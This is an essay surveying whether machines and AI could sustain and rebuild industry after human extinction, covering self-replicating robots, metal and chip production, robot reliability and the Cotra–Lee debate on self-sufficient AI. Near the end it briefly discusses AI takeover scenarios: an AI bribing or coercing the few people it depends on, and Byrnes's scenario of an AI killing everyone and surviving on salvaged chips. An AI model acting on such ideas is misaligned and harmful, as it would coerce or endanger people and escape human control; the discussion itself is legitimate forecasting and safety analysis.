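Spare sensors would be no help once the factory ran out of motor controllers, so the builders would have to predict which parts would fail most often, over a period longer than any test they could run. If the factory could salvage half of the stocked parts from its worn-out machines, it could build twice as much in total, but only if those parts had not worn out themselves.

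A space industry can deal with this limit by ordering more when stocks run low, and Metzger and colleagues suggest slowing the industry's growth if it can't meet its targets for making electronics. A backup has nobody to order from. Slower growth would make its stock last longer, but replacing worn parts would still use it up.

Figures from Metzger and colleagues suggest roughly how close to full closure a backup must get. Electronics make up about 5% of their first set of machines. If that share stayed the same, an industry that made 95% of its own electronics would still import 0.25% of its mass. One tonne of spare electronics would then support 400 tonnes of new machinery, enough to supply replacements for a 100-tonne industry for 20 years if its machines last five years.

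## Which parts can machines not yet make for themselves?

Robots can already assemble copies of themselves from finished parts that people supply, but nobody has built a machine that also makes those parts from raw materials. Ellery (2018), whose main goal is to build such a machine, wrote in *Engineering a lunar photolithoautotroph to thrive on the moon* that no engineered machine could yet replicate itself as living things do. A robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has since assembled a second robot from modules that people made and handed to it.

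In 1967, the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse suggested judging such results by everything a self-replicating machine needs from its surroundings, including prefabricated parts, tools, energy and information. *More Recent Developments* explains that he called this the *Rahmen*, or frame. A machine with a simpler frame is more independent. Zuse began building an automatic assembly machine from standard parts but gave it up in 1974, apparently before it worked.

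### Assembling copies from finished modules

In 2005, a robot at Cornell University built a copy of itself from identical cubes. *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005) presented it as a simple case of physical self-reproduction. Weiss, writing in Science News, describes each cube as a fist-sized plastic block, split along a diagonal into halves that swivel against each other, with its own microprocessor, motor and electromagnets. A stack of four could bend over and place new cubes by swivelling several cubes at once. One copy took about 2.5 minutes, according to a figure caption reproduced in the blog post *Robotics* (2005), and people only refilled two feeding points during that time. The robots also drew their power through contacts in the table, according to The Engineer, a trade magazine. Everything difficult was therefore supplied to the robot, which arranged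 the cubes but made none of the parts inside them, and would still have made none after a hundred generations.

*Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* (Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues at MIT, 2022) examines how robots could build faster by copying themselves. The robot crawls like an inchworm over a lattice of hollow blocks about 10 cm across and carries one new block at a time. If one robot builds a solid cube alone, doubling the length of the cube's side multiplies the building time by about 16, because there are eight times as many blocks and each has to travel twice as far. If the robots also double their own number, the factor falls to 8. If they build larger robots as well, which carry many blocks at once, it falls to 4.

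The 2022 robots copied themselves only in simulation, because the real ones had magnetic joints that were too weak for one robot to build another. Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld, in *Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly*, solved this in 2024 by replacing the magnets with solder. Each robot has eight modules: two grippers, two wrists and four elbows. A person places a module at the pick-up point, the first robot stacks it on the growing second robot, and small built-in heaters melt the solder. Each joint takes about six minutes. Towards the end, the first robot can no longer reach the top of the stack, so the unfinished robot bends into reach, takes the next module and moves out of the way.

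This is real assembly of one robot by another, though it ran for only one generation and a central computer planned the movements. Smith and colleagues also tested a robot walking back and forth on a beam and recorded a failure rate of 7.1%, mainly because the robot could not detect a failed step. If that rate applies to each step, a robot has slightly less than an even chance of taking ten steps in a row without a failure.

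Columbia University's work on "robot metabolism" is closer to repair than to copying. In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) built a bar-shaped robot called a Truss Link, which is 28 cm long, stretches to 43 cm and has a magnet at each end. One link can only crawl forwards or backwards. Six can join into a tetrahedron that topples across the floor, and adding a seventh as a walking stick makes it about two-thirds faster on a slope. The researchers' definition allows a metabolising robot to take in only energy and robot parts, and to get physical help only from robots made of the same components, but it does not specify where the parts come from.

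An operator at a keyboard controlled every physical experiment. The team made 37 attempts to fold a flat shape into a tetrahedron while they adjusted the floor and an obstacle and the operator learned to steer. The first success came on the sixth try after the last adjustment. Next, a seven-link robot on a platform reached down through a slot and lifted six loose links so that they could close into a tetrahedron. The team needed 61 trials to work out how to do this, and three of the last ten attempts succeeded. The new robot had one link fewer than its helper, so it was not a full copy.

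One robot found a spare link, latched onto it, shed the link it was replacing, and fitted the spare in its place. This result is more useful for a backup because a population of such machines could keep going for some time by taking good modules from broken machines, which would make its stocked parts last longer.

### From modules to ore

The Truss Link also shows how much harder it is to manufacture parts than to assemble them. Each one contains over $200 of materials: two linear motors, a microcontroller, a Wi-Fi antenna, a voltage regulator, two lithium batteries, neodymium magnets, springs, screws and a printed plastic shell. A printer can make the shell if it has plastic. Making the rest would require a lithium plant, a rare-earth refinery, a wire mill, a spring maker and a chip factory, all of which also contain motors and chips.

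Printers that make some of their own parts have the same problem. RepRap, an open-source family of 3D printers, can print many of the plastic pieces for another printer, but people buy the motors, electronics and metal rods and assemble the new machine. Owners can repeat this for any number of generations because they buy the difficult parts each time. *More Recent Developments*, which surveys work up to about 2020, found that no printer could yet produce without help a complete robot with its electronics, motors and power source.

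Building machines from fewer types of part would help. The same survey describes a proposal by Will Langford and colleagues to use just thirteen, covering structure, bending joints, electronics and movement. A factory would then have fewer products to make, but it would need nearly as many materials, since even one type of circuit needs conductors, insulators and semiconductors.

### Metals and the chemicals that extract them

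In *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026), Peter Marinko, a metallurgist and industrial process engineer in Sweden, objects that discussions of self-copying spacecraft give a single sentence to the hardest stage, in which the probe mines local material and builds a copy. He thinks that digging is easy and that the difficulty begins with beneficiation, the concentration of useful minerals from ordinary rock. On Earth this relies on gravity to sink heavy grains, water for flotation tanks that lift chosen minerals on bubbles, and air to burn fuel in furnaces. An asteroid offers none of these. Magnets and electric fields could in principle sort the grains, but nobody has shown this at industrial scale in microgravity, and both work poorly on fine dust that clings together.

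The next stage, turning minerals into metal, requires carbon or hydrogen to remove the oxygen, other chemicals to carry off impurities, and a furnace lined with refractories (materials that survive extreme heat). The linings are also made in a hot furnace, so the first furnace has to arrive ready-made and then produce linings faster than it wears them out. In space, the factory must also recover nearly all of its chemicals. Marinko knows of no study that has worked out this loop in full engineering detail.

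The recovery rate matters a great deal. If a process uses $c$ kilograms of a scarce chemical for each kilogram of metal and recovers a fraction $\rho$ of it, a stock $R$ is enough for

$$M=\frac{R}{c\,(1-\rho)}$$

kilograms of metal. With equal weights of chemical and metal and 99% recovery, one tonne of the chemical is enough for 100 tonnes of metal, about the mass of a single NASA lunar factory. At 99.9% recovery, it is enough for ten. A chemical plant on Earth can top up its tanks, so it has little reason to reach such figures for cheap chemicals.

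Ellery is much more hopeful. In *Are self replicating machines feasible* (2016), he concluded that there were many problems but "no fundamental hurdles". He wants to build a self-replicating machine from lunar materials, with 3D printers, printed motors, and chemical plants to process the raw minerals. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), he calls the Moon an ideal base for manufacturing and argues that a probe could even build a nuclear reactor there, modelled on Britain's early Magnox stations. That paper is about where to look for traces of alien probes, so its claims concern what a capable visitor could do. In Ellery's scheme, most of the mass comes from lunar minerals, and asteroids supply what lunar rock lacks.

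The two men disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Marinko accepts that physics allows a self-replicating probe, but doubts that a set of machines light enough to launch could run every process it needs. Both this doubt and the claim of "no fundamental hurdles" could be correct, because a factory could be possible to build but too heavy to launch. A commenter on Marinko's article pointed out that Ellery had worked on many of these processes, but still shared Marinko's scepticism.

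Location also matters a great deal. The Moon has a sixth of the Earth's gravity, so heavy grains still sink there, but it has no air and little water. Another reader suggested spinning the equipment on a carousel to simulate gravity on an asteroid. A backup on Earth would have gravity, air, water, rich ores, clay for furnace bricks and plenty of scrap steel, so most of Marinko's first two objections would not apply. They apply fully only to the backups that would be safest from a disaster on Earth.

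It may also be possible to use less metal. Jensen (2023), in *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations*, plans to build mainly with the oxides that make up over 80% of common asteroids. Mirrors and lenses would focus sunlight to melt them at around 1,200 °C into glassy rods and tiles, and magnets would pull out grains of iron and nickel for printing metal parts. This makes sense for walls and frames, but the method still needs magnetic sorting and equipment that can hold molten rock, and glass tiles cannot replace the iron and wire in a motor.

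### Motors, insulation and power

None of the modular robots could make the motors they depended on. *More Recent Developments* reports that Ellery regards printing motors as a key hurdle. Motors drive the excavators, mills, pumps and printers. A simple motor consists of coils of insulated wire around iron cores, and a shaft that turns in bearings. The iron and wire are old technology, but good bearings need surfaces that are round and smooth to within thousandths of a millimetre, and dust ruins them quickly. In a vacuum, ordinary oil evaporates and bare metal surfaces can weld together. A factory could use plain sleeves instead of ball bearings, or joints that bend instead of sliding, but sleeves wear faster and bending joints can't turn all the way round.

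Marinko's best example of a neglected component is wire insulation. Nearly all electrical insulation on Earth is plastic made from oil and gas, which formed from ancient living things. Glass fibre, ceramics and mica also insulate, but they are heavy and brittle, and coating thin wire with them requires quite different machinery.

His readers had two sensible replies. Glass made from local rock might be enough at low voltages. A factory could also make methane from carbon and water, then use ordinary chemistry to turn it into plastics. Carbon is scarce on the Moon, but one reader put the organic content of carbon-rich meteorites at roughly 3 to 5%, so a kilogram of organic material would take at least 20 to 33 kg of rock. That seems manageable for wire coatings, but the factory would also have to copy the chemical works that makes them.

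A factory might avoid using solar cells for power because they need highly purified silicon. Ellery thinks that solar cells dominate in space by historical accident and that good alternatives exist. One uses mirrors to heat a metal surface until it gives off electrons, which a cooler surface collects as a current. This has no moving parts, but the hot surface has to last for years. Mirrors could also supply heat to a steam or gas engine, which is easier to make but needs bearings.

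Batteries allow more compromise. The robots at Columbia and the 2022 robots at MIT used lithium cells because small machines need to be light, but a factory on the ground can use heavy batteries, such as the century-old nickel-iron type, or store heat in rock to run its engines at night. Mobile robots with heavier batteries would have less range, so they would have to work closer to a charging point or trail a cable.

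### Why chips are the worst case

A chip factory must be much cleaner than a steel furnace, because slight contamination that would only lower the quality of steel leaves no working chips. Chips need silicon with no more than about one foreign atom in a billion. The factory then lays down and etches dozens of patterned layers, and on advanced chips each layer must line up with the last to within a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). The process can take around a thousand steps. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, the fraction of good chips after $n$ steps is $p^n$. With a thousand steps, a success rate of 99.9% per step leaves 37% of the chips working, and 99% leaves about one in 23,000.

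A large industry deals with this by specialising, so that one company makes only lenses and another only a particular gas. Marinko estimates that a modern chip plant draws on tens of thousands of specialised inputs, and says that fitting such a plant into a 500 kg probe, or even a 100-tonne seed factory, "may be the entire problem". A small factory needs almost as many kinds of process as a large one, even to make only a few hundred chips a year. One of his readers, who appears to work in the chip industry, agreed that semiconductors are by far the biggest obstacle, but noted that space already provides the vacuum that chip makers on Earth have to create in expensive chambers.

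The factory needs an AI to run it, so the substitutes have to be judged by how much computing power they provide. A small language model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) offers a rough comparison. It needs about 16 billion arithmetic operations to produce each word fragment. Leading models are much larger, so this comparison favors the substitutes.

| Hardware | Approximate speed | Shortest time for one word fragment |
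|---|---|---|
| AI chip of 2022 (Nvidia H100) | 10¹⁵ operations a second | Well under a second |
| Home computer chip of 1993 (Intel Pentium) | 6 × 10⁷ operations a second | 4 to 5 minutes |
| First commercial microprocessor, 1971 (Intel 4004) | Under 10⁵ simple operations a second | About 2 days |
| Vacuum-tube computer of 1945 (ENIAC) | 5 × 10³ additions a second | More than 5 weeks |

Coarser chips have larger features, which tolerate more dust and less exact alignment during manufacture. A chip like the 1993 Pentium has about 3 million transistors, compared with 80 billion on the H100. A thousand such chips working together perfectly could run the model at several word fragments a second, and storing it would take about 4,000 memory chips of the same period. An AI could therefore run on locally made chips of this kind, though it would be slow and use a lot of power. But the factories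 of 1993 also needed very pure silicon, clean rooms and hundreds of steps, so a backup would still need a serious chip plant. A plant making chips at the 1971 level would be simpler, but the AI would be hopelessly slow. Two of Marinko's readers observed that older electronics often survive age or radiation better than newer designs, which is an advantage for a machine that must last.

**Electron-beam writing** uses a focused beam of electrons to draw very fine patterns directly on a chip, without the masks and giant optical machines of a normal plant. Each chip can be as powerful as an ordinary one, but production is slow because the beam draws one spot at a time. The writing time is $t=DA/I$, where $D$ is the electric charge needed per unit of area, $A$ is the area exposed and $I$ is the beam current. With plausible values of 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre and one nanoampere, a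 square centimetre takes about 28 hours. Thirty fully exposed layers would take 35 days, so one machine could write about ten chips a year. A higher current is faster but blurs fine detail. The plant would still need pure silicon and all the other steps between exposures.

**Vacuum tubes** need only metal, glass or ceramic, and a vacuum, so they are the best match for lunar materials. They could switch motors, run radios and control simple machines, but they could not run the AI. Matching the raw speed of one H100 would take about 200 billion copies of ENIAC, which drew around 150 kilowatts. Together they would draw about 1,500 times the power that Ellery gives for the whole of present civilisation. Microscopic tubes would be far more efficient, but making them would again require the chip plant.

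**Mechanical control.** Jensen's asteroid factory would use cams and similar devices for repetitive jobs, at roughly the technical level of the 18th or 19th century. The first payload from Earth would carry a base station, four robots and several thousand circuit boards. In his simulation, these grow in twelve years to 3,000 robots with electronic brains and over 23,500 other pieces of equipment, most of which have no electronic brain. Only about one machine in nine would need a chip. Mechanical control is the most attractive of the local substitutes because it reduces the need for computing. But a machine run by cams can't respond to a broken tool or an unexpected rock, so the few robots with chips would have to notice every fault. Jensen has simulated this division of labour but not built it.

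**Stored chips.** A stock of modern chips would preserve full computing power, and it is the only way to run a large AI without a modern chip plant. As with any stocked part, the supply limits how long the system can last. Suppose a backup used Jensen's methods to build its factory and then kept 100 robots in service, each with a circuit board that lasted ten years. It would need ten boards a year, so 3,000 spares would last 300 years if they did not decay on the shelf. The computers that run the AI would need a similar reserve. On Earth, chips salvaged from a dead civilisation could extend the supply.

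The most credible arrangement would therefore use stored chips to run the AI and a few capable robots, and cams, tubes or very coarse chips to run everything else. It could last a long time, but it would not be fully self-replicating, because the factory couldn't replace the stored chips.

### Tests that could settle the argument

Marinko asks for a process flowsheet listing all the materials and energy that enter and leave each step, for example on the route from meteorite iron to finished machine parts with no supplies from Earth. Ellery or anyone else could do the first part of this work on paper. If the totals don't balance, or the equipment is heavier than any rocket can lift, there is no need to build it. Otherwise, a closed test plant could make machine parts from artificial lunar soil and measure how much of each chemical it lost per cycle. Whether that loss was 1% or 0.1% would make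 a large difference to the stock the factory had to carry.

The furnace problem is equally easy to test. A furnace could fire replacement linings from the same soil until its own lining failed. It would have to make at least one good replacement in that time to keep itself running, and more than one for the number of furnaces to grow. Engineers could run a printed motor with glass-insulated wire in a dusty vacuum until it wore out, to see whether it lasted longer than the factory took to make another. Testing whether magnets can sort dust in microgravity would require an experiment in orbit.

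Whether machines could make their own chips is harder to settle. A miniature chip plant that started from rock and made the chips for its own controllers would show that they could, but one failed attempt would not show that a better plant was impossible.

Ageing is the hardest of Marinko's objections to test. He lists radiation damage, slow creep in metals, atoms drifting across soldered joints, and fine whiskers of tin and zinc that grow from metal surfaces and can cause short circuits. Engineers have almost no experience of machines running for more than about 50 years, and the Voyager spacecraft have lasted that long partly because their controllers switched instruments off. Laboratories can use heat and radiation to speed up some of this damage, but different kinds speed up by different amounts. A part that passes an accelerated test may therefore still fail in its second century from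 damage that develops too slowly to appear in the test.

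## How close are AI and robots to running without people?

After human extinction, even a fully equipped factory would stop unless AI could make the decisions and robots could do the physical work. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) proposed a milestone that covers both. A self-sufficient AI is a set of AI systems together with the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry. If every human suddenly died, it could keep making copies of itself until it reached hard physical limits.

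Cotra works at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and she studies whether AI could take over the world. She defined self-sufficient AI to give forecasters a clearer target than "artificial general intelligence", which people define in many ways, and not to design a backup. Her definition covers most of what a backup would need at the level of continuation. However, it requires the AI to keep growing, which a backup doesn't have to do, and it leaves out a backup's task of bringing people back.

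To run without people, AI systems would first have to keep the power on, using robots to maintain, repair and eventually replace the power stations, the cables and the buildings that house the computers. Making more copies of themselves would be harder. For a while they could shrink their models to fit more on the same hardware. After that, robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and put up new buildings and power stations. Over longer periods the systems would have to find substitutes for materials that ran out, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. In January 2026 Cotra thought AI clearly could not yet do all this.

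An AI that has shown its skill only in a laboratory is not a backup until robots are on site and have done the work there. People might develop an AI that could run every power station and still leave human crews in charge. If the crews then died, the AI would have to build robots and get them into position while the grid was failing, and many grids would probably go down within days because they need so much attention. Cotra is content for her milestone to depend on deployment too. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work within about two years of being able to, and she thinks anyone who doubts this has a real disagreement with her about the future.

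### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra put the chance of self-sufficient AI within ten years at better than even. Lee put the chance within twenty years below 10%. His median estimate was fifty years, and he saw a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee bases his forecast mainly on how slowly other robots have spread. Six years before the debate, he wrote about Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunches around a university campus at four miles an hour. They worked well, needed no major breakthrough, and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Waymo has working driverless taxis but will still need years to build enough of them. Lee thinks nobody yet has a humanoid robot that can do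 everything a person can. Once someone does, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones.

Cotra thinks humanoid robots are not very useful now mainly because their AI is poor, and less because of their bodies. If that is right, better AI would make many existing robots useful at once. Her forecast assumes that companies automate physical work and software work in parallel, and that AI becomes much more intelligent overall. She also allows that very capable AI could bypass humanoids by directing laboratory work and developing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but he thinks it could require a different kind of technology that takes decades to develop, and robot statistics can't resolve this part of their disagreement.

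Cotra would like to see a graph of how many humanoid robots the world makes, but nobody can yet draw it precisely because the counts differ. For 2025, the research firm Omdia expected about 13,000, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026), while CGTN (2026) reports around 18,000 from another firm, IDC. For the first half of 2026, TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives 19,100, and Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives more than 22,000. A Chinese industry alliance claims over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). Whichever count is right, growth is very fast. Counterpoint's figure is nearly four times that of a year earlier,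 and the firm projects more than 50,000 for all of 2026.

If output is 50,000 robots in 2026 and doubles every year, makers would have shipped about 13 million by the end of 2033 and 100 million by the end of 2036, roughly when Cotra's ten years run out. Ten doublings in a row would be remarkable, but this arithmetic doesn't rule out her forecast.

The uses of these robots are less encouraging. Counterpoint Research estimates that more than 60% of the shipments went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data, 13% to manufacturing, and 5% to warehouses and logistics. The last two groups total about 4,000 robots. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* cites a very different estimate from Smart Analytics Global, which puts industrial and commercial use at over 70%. Smart Analytics Global may count some robots as commercial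 that Counterpoint counts as entertainment, such as those hired out to dance at events.

Figures from the International Federation of Robotics fit Counterpoint's account better. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* reports that the federation counted about 7,000 humanoids sold for industrial and professional use in 2025. Many were not doing productive work, and carmakers were testing one or two per plant, or dozens at most. By comparison, factories installed about 542,000 ordinary industrial robots in 2024.

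### Hands

Lee considers the human hand especially hard to match because it combines many touch sensors with very precise movement. A robot can dance more easily than it can pick up something fragile. The debate's moderator, Clara Collier, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues that engineers don't even have sensors that can record what a hand feels, so they have no good data for training an AI to use a hand. Others reply that robots could rely on different senses. Driverless cars, for example, have cameras that are worse than eyes, but make up for it with radar and laser ranging.

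Remote control can help show whether a robot is limited by its body or its AI, because a human operator replaces only the AI. Students have built fingerless robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal under human control. This supports Cotra's view that better AI could do much more with existing bodies. However, a cooking demonstration is too short to test how well the robots withstand wear.

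Wear is currently a serious problem. Peng (2026), in *人形机器人的寿命短板*, an article on the short working lives of humanoid robots, quotes a manager whose company bought hands that broke after lifting about 5 kg some 50 times. The supplier called this an isolated case and claimed that its hands lasted up to a million cycles in its own tests under load. According to a development head at a warehouse robotics firm, whose figures may be more typical, hands from the leading makers last for 300,000 to 500,000 grasps, or one to two months in a warehouse robot that grasps things 8,000 to 10,000 times a day.

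Time Weekly's *单只成本超6000美元，只能用6周！马斯克也解不开的机器人灵巧手到底难在哪？* (2026) cites a report that Tesla's robot hand lasted six weeks in training on parcel sorting. Each hand cost over $6,000, according to the report, and a working robot needed nearly $100,000 of replacement parts a year. At that rate, a backup that kept 100 such robots working would use about 1,700 hands a year. A century's supply would be over 170,000 hands and cost about a billion dollars, and the hands would have to remain usable in storage until they were needed.

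The company also has trouble making the hands. The Information's *Tesla's Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reports that Tesla increased production of Optimus roughly tenfold in a few months but still could not build it reliably at scale. Playtech's *Tesla Optimus se lovește de o problemă neașteptată*, a Romanian summary of that report, puts August output at a few hundred robots a week, most of which Tesla keeps for testing and training. The hand and forearm of Optimus, Musk's candidate for the first von Neumann machine, contain over 100 screws and other small parts, and people still do much of the assembly.

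A backup might avoid the problem by not using such hands. Lee points out that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned other machines to suit them, for instance with bigger knobs. The warehouse developer whom Peng quotes thinks two-finger grippers basically last long enough, but objects that they can't pick up the million or so kinds of product in a warehouse. A backup factory would handle far fewer kinds of object, and its designers could shape every tray, bolt and lever to fit one tough gripper. Lee's point about hands would therefore matter much less inside the factory, though it would still apply wherever robots must use things made for people.

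### Breakdowns and working hours

Lee also complains that robot bodies break. A robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor is not worth buying. He describes a million-dollar prototype that runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repair after a few days, whereas a human body can work for 10, 20 or 30 years.

For a backup, the price matters less than the labour. If a robot works for an average of $\tau$ hours between failures and each repair takes $r$ hours of robot work, the population spends a share

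$$f=\frac{r}{\tau}$$

of its working time on repairs. Robots that failed after every 100 hours and took 10 hours to mend would lose a tenth of their time, which a backup could afford. If the repairs took 100 hours, the robots would do nothing except mend one another. Lee accepts a version of this. If an AI needed only a thousand bodies, he says, it could manage with robots that broke down every week.

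The formula assumes that robots can do the repairs, but there is much less evidence for this than for their ability to walk or carry boxes. At Columbia, a robot controlled by an operator at a keyboard replaced one of its own magnetic links. Changing a worn motor inside a sealed joint would be much harder.

Measured working hours are also low. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes about 15 humanoids that load parts at a Chinese maker of wheel bearings. In a year they ran for around 1,000 hours and completed over 60,000 parts, with a success rate above 98%. One load takes a robot 35 to 40 seconds, so 60,000 loads would take roughly 600 to 670 hours. This suggests that the 1,000 hours are a total for the whole group, in which case each robot averaged fewer than 100 hours in the year.

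The robots are also slower than a skilled worker, who needs about 15 seconds, or a fixed robotic arm, which can take as little as 10. For a backup with centuries to spare, the failure rate would matter more than the speed. At the robots' pace, a 2% failure rate means about two failed loads an hour for each robot, and a person or another machine has to clear each one. City News Service adds that humanoids are not expected to take on more technical car-production jobs, such as welding and fitting wiring, for at least another eight years.

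### What people know but have not written down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know details such as which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine, and many have never written them down. An AI that had read every textbook would also lack this knowledge.

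Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this know-how while the experts are still at work, because automating their jobs would be profitable. Cotra adds that a sufficiently intelligent AI could rediscover the know-how by trial and error, though it would do the job badly at first. Lee doubts that the profit would be large, since chip plants have already automated most routine work and keep people mainly to fix machines. Cotra replies that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, can't expand fast enough to meet demand, so anything that helped build new plants would be very valuable. Lee agrees that more plants would be profitable, but suspects that they are hard to build because expertise is scarce.

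Collier raised the further difficulty that the incentive to automate is strong at TSMC but weaker at the thousands of firms that supply its suppliers. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do the jobs at those firms, much as language models learned coding, essay writing and conversation together from one broad body of training data.

Neither of them offers a measurement, and Lee admits he doesn't know the industry well enough to have a strong view. Simpler factories provide some indirect evidence. Peng reports that when AgiBot, the largest maker of humanoids, put its robots into a tablet factory, its staff expected an easy start but had to fix dozens of problems. One of AgiBot's quality engineers spent more than three months at a parts supplier immediately after joining the company. The robots at the bearing plant needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily,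 because the workshop, unlike the laboratory, had oil, changing light and people walking past.

These cases support Lee's view that written instructions are not enough. They also support Cotra's view that practice can fill the gap, except that human engineers worked out what had gone wrong. A fairer test would be to let an AI run an old, relatively simple chip plant while its staff watched, and record every time they had to step in. Each intervention would reveal something that nobody had written down. The test would have to continue until some of the equipment had worn out and the plant had replaced it, since the people who build chip-making machines have unwritten knowledge too.

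### Scattered jobs and the last 1%

Much human work happens in places that are hard to reach. Lee mentions mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace cables, and moving through crawl spaces to connect them. If a material comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines can't, even if that is only 1% of the work. These workers can't all live in one town, so Lee thinks far more than a few thousand people would be needed.

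A backup could be smaller than today's industrial economy because it would not have to supply eight billion people. It could be built around one site with a limited range of materials, though each material it gave up would make closure harder.

Some workplaces already run for a while with nobody present. In Japan, the robot maker FANUC has for years run a plant where robots assemble other robots for weeks at a time without workers on the floor. In Western Australia, the mining company Rio Tinto uses driverless ore trucks that controllers supervise from Perth, about 1,500 km away. In both cases, people still do the maintenance and bring in what the site can't make. A useful measure for a backup would be the longest time between human visits, which is now closer to weeks than decades.

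Market forces may not do much to lengthen the time that machines can run without people. For most jobs, a simple robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and tougher than a humanoid, and it can do 90% or more of the work if a person brings it a box of parts. Lee therefore expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of many jobs, hire people for the rest and expand that arrangement. This is a good reason to doubt that ordinary business will produce self-sufficient AI by 2036, but a weaker reason to think that nobody could build it. The builders of a backup would have to deliberately pay to automate the last 1%, at a price no ordinary company would accept.

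Lee recalls that ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99% of cases, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. Express News' *Chinese robot completes six-day factory shift with 99% success rate* (2026) gives both figures, in different places, as the success rate of a robot that performed more than 60,000 tasks in six days on a production line. At that pace, 99% would mean about 100 failures a day and 99.99% about one.

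How robots fail matters as well as how often. In 2026 AgiBot livestreamed six robots working a 24-hour shift in a Shanghai convenience store. NDTV's *Two Humanoid Robots Fail 24-Hour Convenience Store Shift Challenge* (2026) reports that they completed 1,730 tasks, including making 147 coffees, and that four of the six performed adequately. The cleaning robot came across a full rubbish bin, left its route, went out of the shop and didn't come back. A person could have fetched it in a minute, but in a backup running without people, another robot would have to notice that it was missing, find it and bring it back.

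### How long AI can work by itself

Software could cause a failure like that as easily as the robot's body could, so the reliability of AI matters too. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR mainly uses software tasks with clear goals and results that a computer can check, so a long time horizon is weak evidence that an AI could run a mine or a furnace.

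A 50% success rate is also much too low for a caretaker. If an AI were equally likely to fail at any moment, its success rate on a task of length $t$ would be $2^{-t/h}$, where $h$ is its time horizon. For 99% success, the task could last only about $h/69$. An AI that completed 40-hour tasks half the time would therefore complete tasks of about 35 minutes 99% of the time. Real failures don't follow such a simple rule, and a second AI could catch many of them, but copies of the same model are likely to overlook the same things.

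Physical industry is full of unclear goals, late deliveries and faults nobody has seen before. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) treats the gap between AI's performance on clean and messy tasks as one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AI. Attempts to measure this gap include simulated vending machine businesses and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. In January 2026, Cotra gave running a profitable vending machine as an example of a task a leading model still couldn't do. She thought AI agents lagged behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory. Later models may have narrowed the gap, but a backup would need both abilities more than almost any business does.

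### Counting the people AI still needs

Cotra wants researchers to map the whole AI industry, from mines and power stations to chip plants, and record which jobs people do and which machines do. They could then use the map to calculate how many people it takes to keep the present population of AI systems going, and track that number over time. Nobody has calculated it yet, but Cotra guesses that it is tens of millions, and Lee doesn't disagree.

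It would be difficult to decide whom to count because, as Collier pointed out, chips and power are hard to separate from the rest of the economy. A farmer who feeds a chip engineer is needed only as long as the engineer is, so counting everyone who supports the industry today would greatly overstate the number of jobs that robots would have to take over.

Cotra and Lee also disagree about how few people could keep a society running before robots can do everything. Cotra imagines millions of robots, with a few thousand people doing the remaining work. The people would need no special skills, because they would wear cameras and earpieces and the AI would tell them what to do. Lee thinks a society run like this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but he expects it to need tens of millions of people.

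Cotra cares about the difference because an AI that needed only a thousand people might be able to bribe or coerce them. Reducing the number of people a backup needs from 30 million to 1,000 would be very impressive, but it would still not be enough after an extinction, since the machines would eventually need repairs that nobody was left to make. Such a system could be extremely valuable if a catastrophe left a thousand survivors in a refuge, because they could keep a chip plant running without understanding it. A machine backup could therefore become useful after a near-extinction well before it could help after an extinction.

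### Living off what people left behind

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks a much smaller start would be enough. His scenario was about whether an AI could kill everyone and keep running, but it applies equally well to a backup. He imagines that everyone on Earth has died, leaving one AI as capable as John von Neumann, which runs on a single chip connected to a solar panel and controls two robots. The robots can start another copy of the AI whenever they find another chip and solar panel, and they can build more robots from salvaged parts to help with the work.

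This removes most of the hard manufacturing from the early years. Solar panels can work for 30 years, and Byrnes cites reports that graphics chips last for decades, perhaps longer if the robots keep them cool and free of dust. Ordinary houses contain usable chips, and he thinks data centres hold hundreds of millions more. It would be a long time before the AI could run a chip industry, but he thinks it would have all the time it needed.

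One critic replied that the power grid would fail within days or weeks, shutting down the AI. Byrnes had included the solar panel for this reason. Many home solar systems shut down when the grid does, but a competent electrical engineer could work around that with car batteries and some wire, and so could an AI of the kind he describes. The critic then accepted that such an AI could rebuild supply chains, though painfully and slowly.

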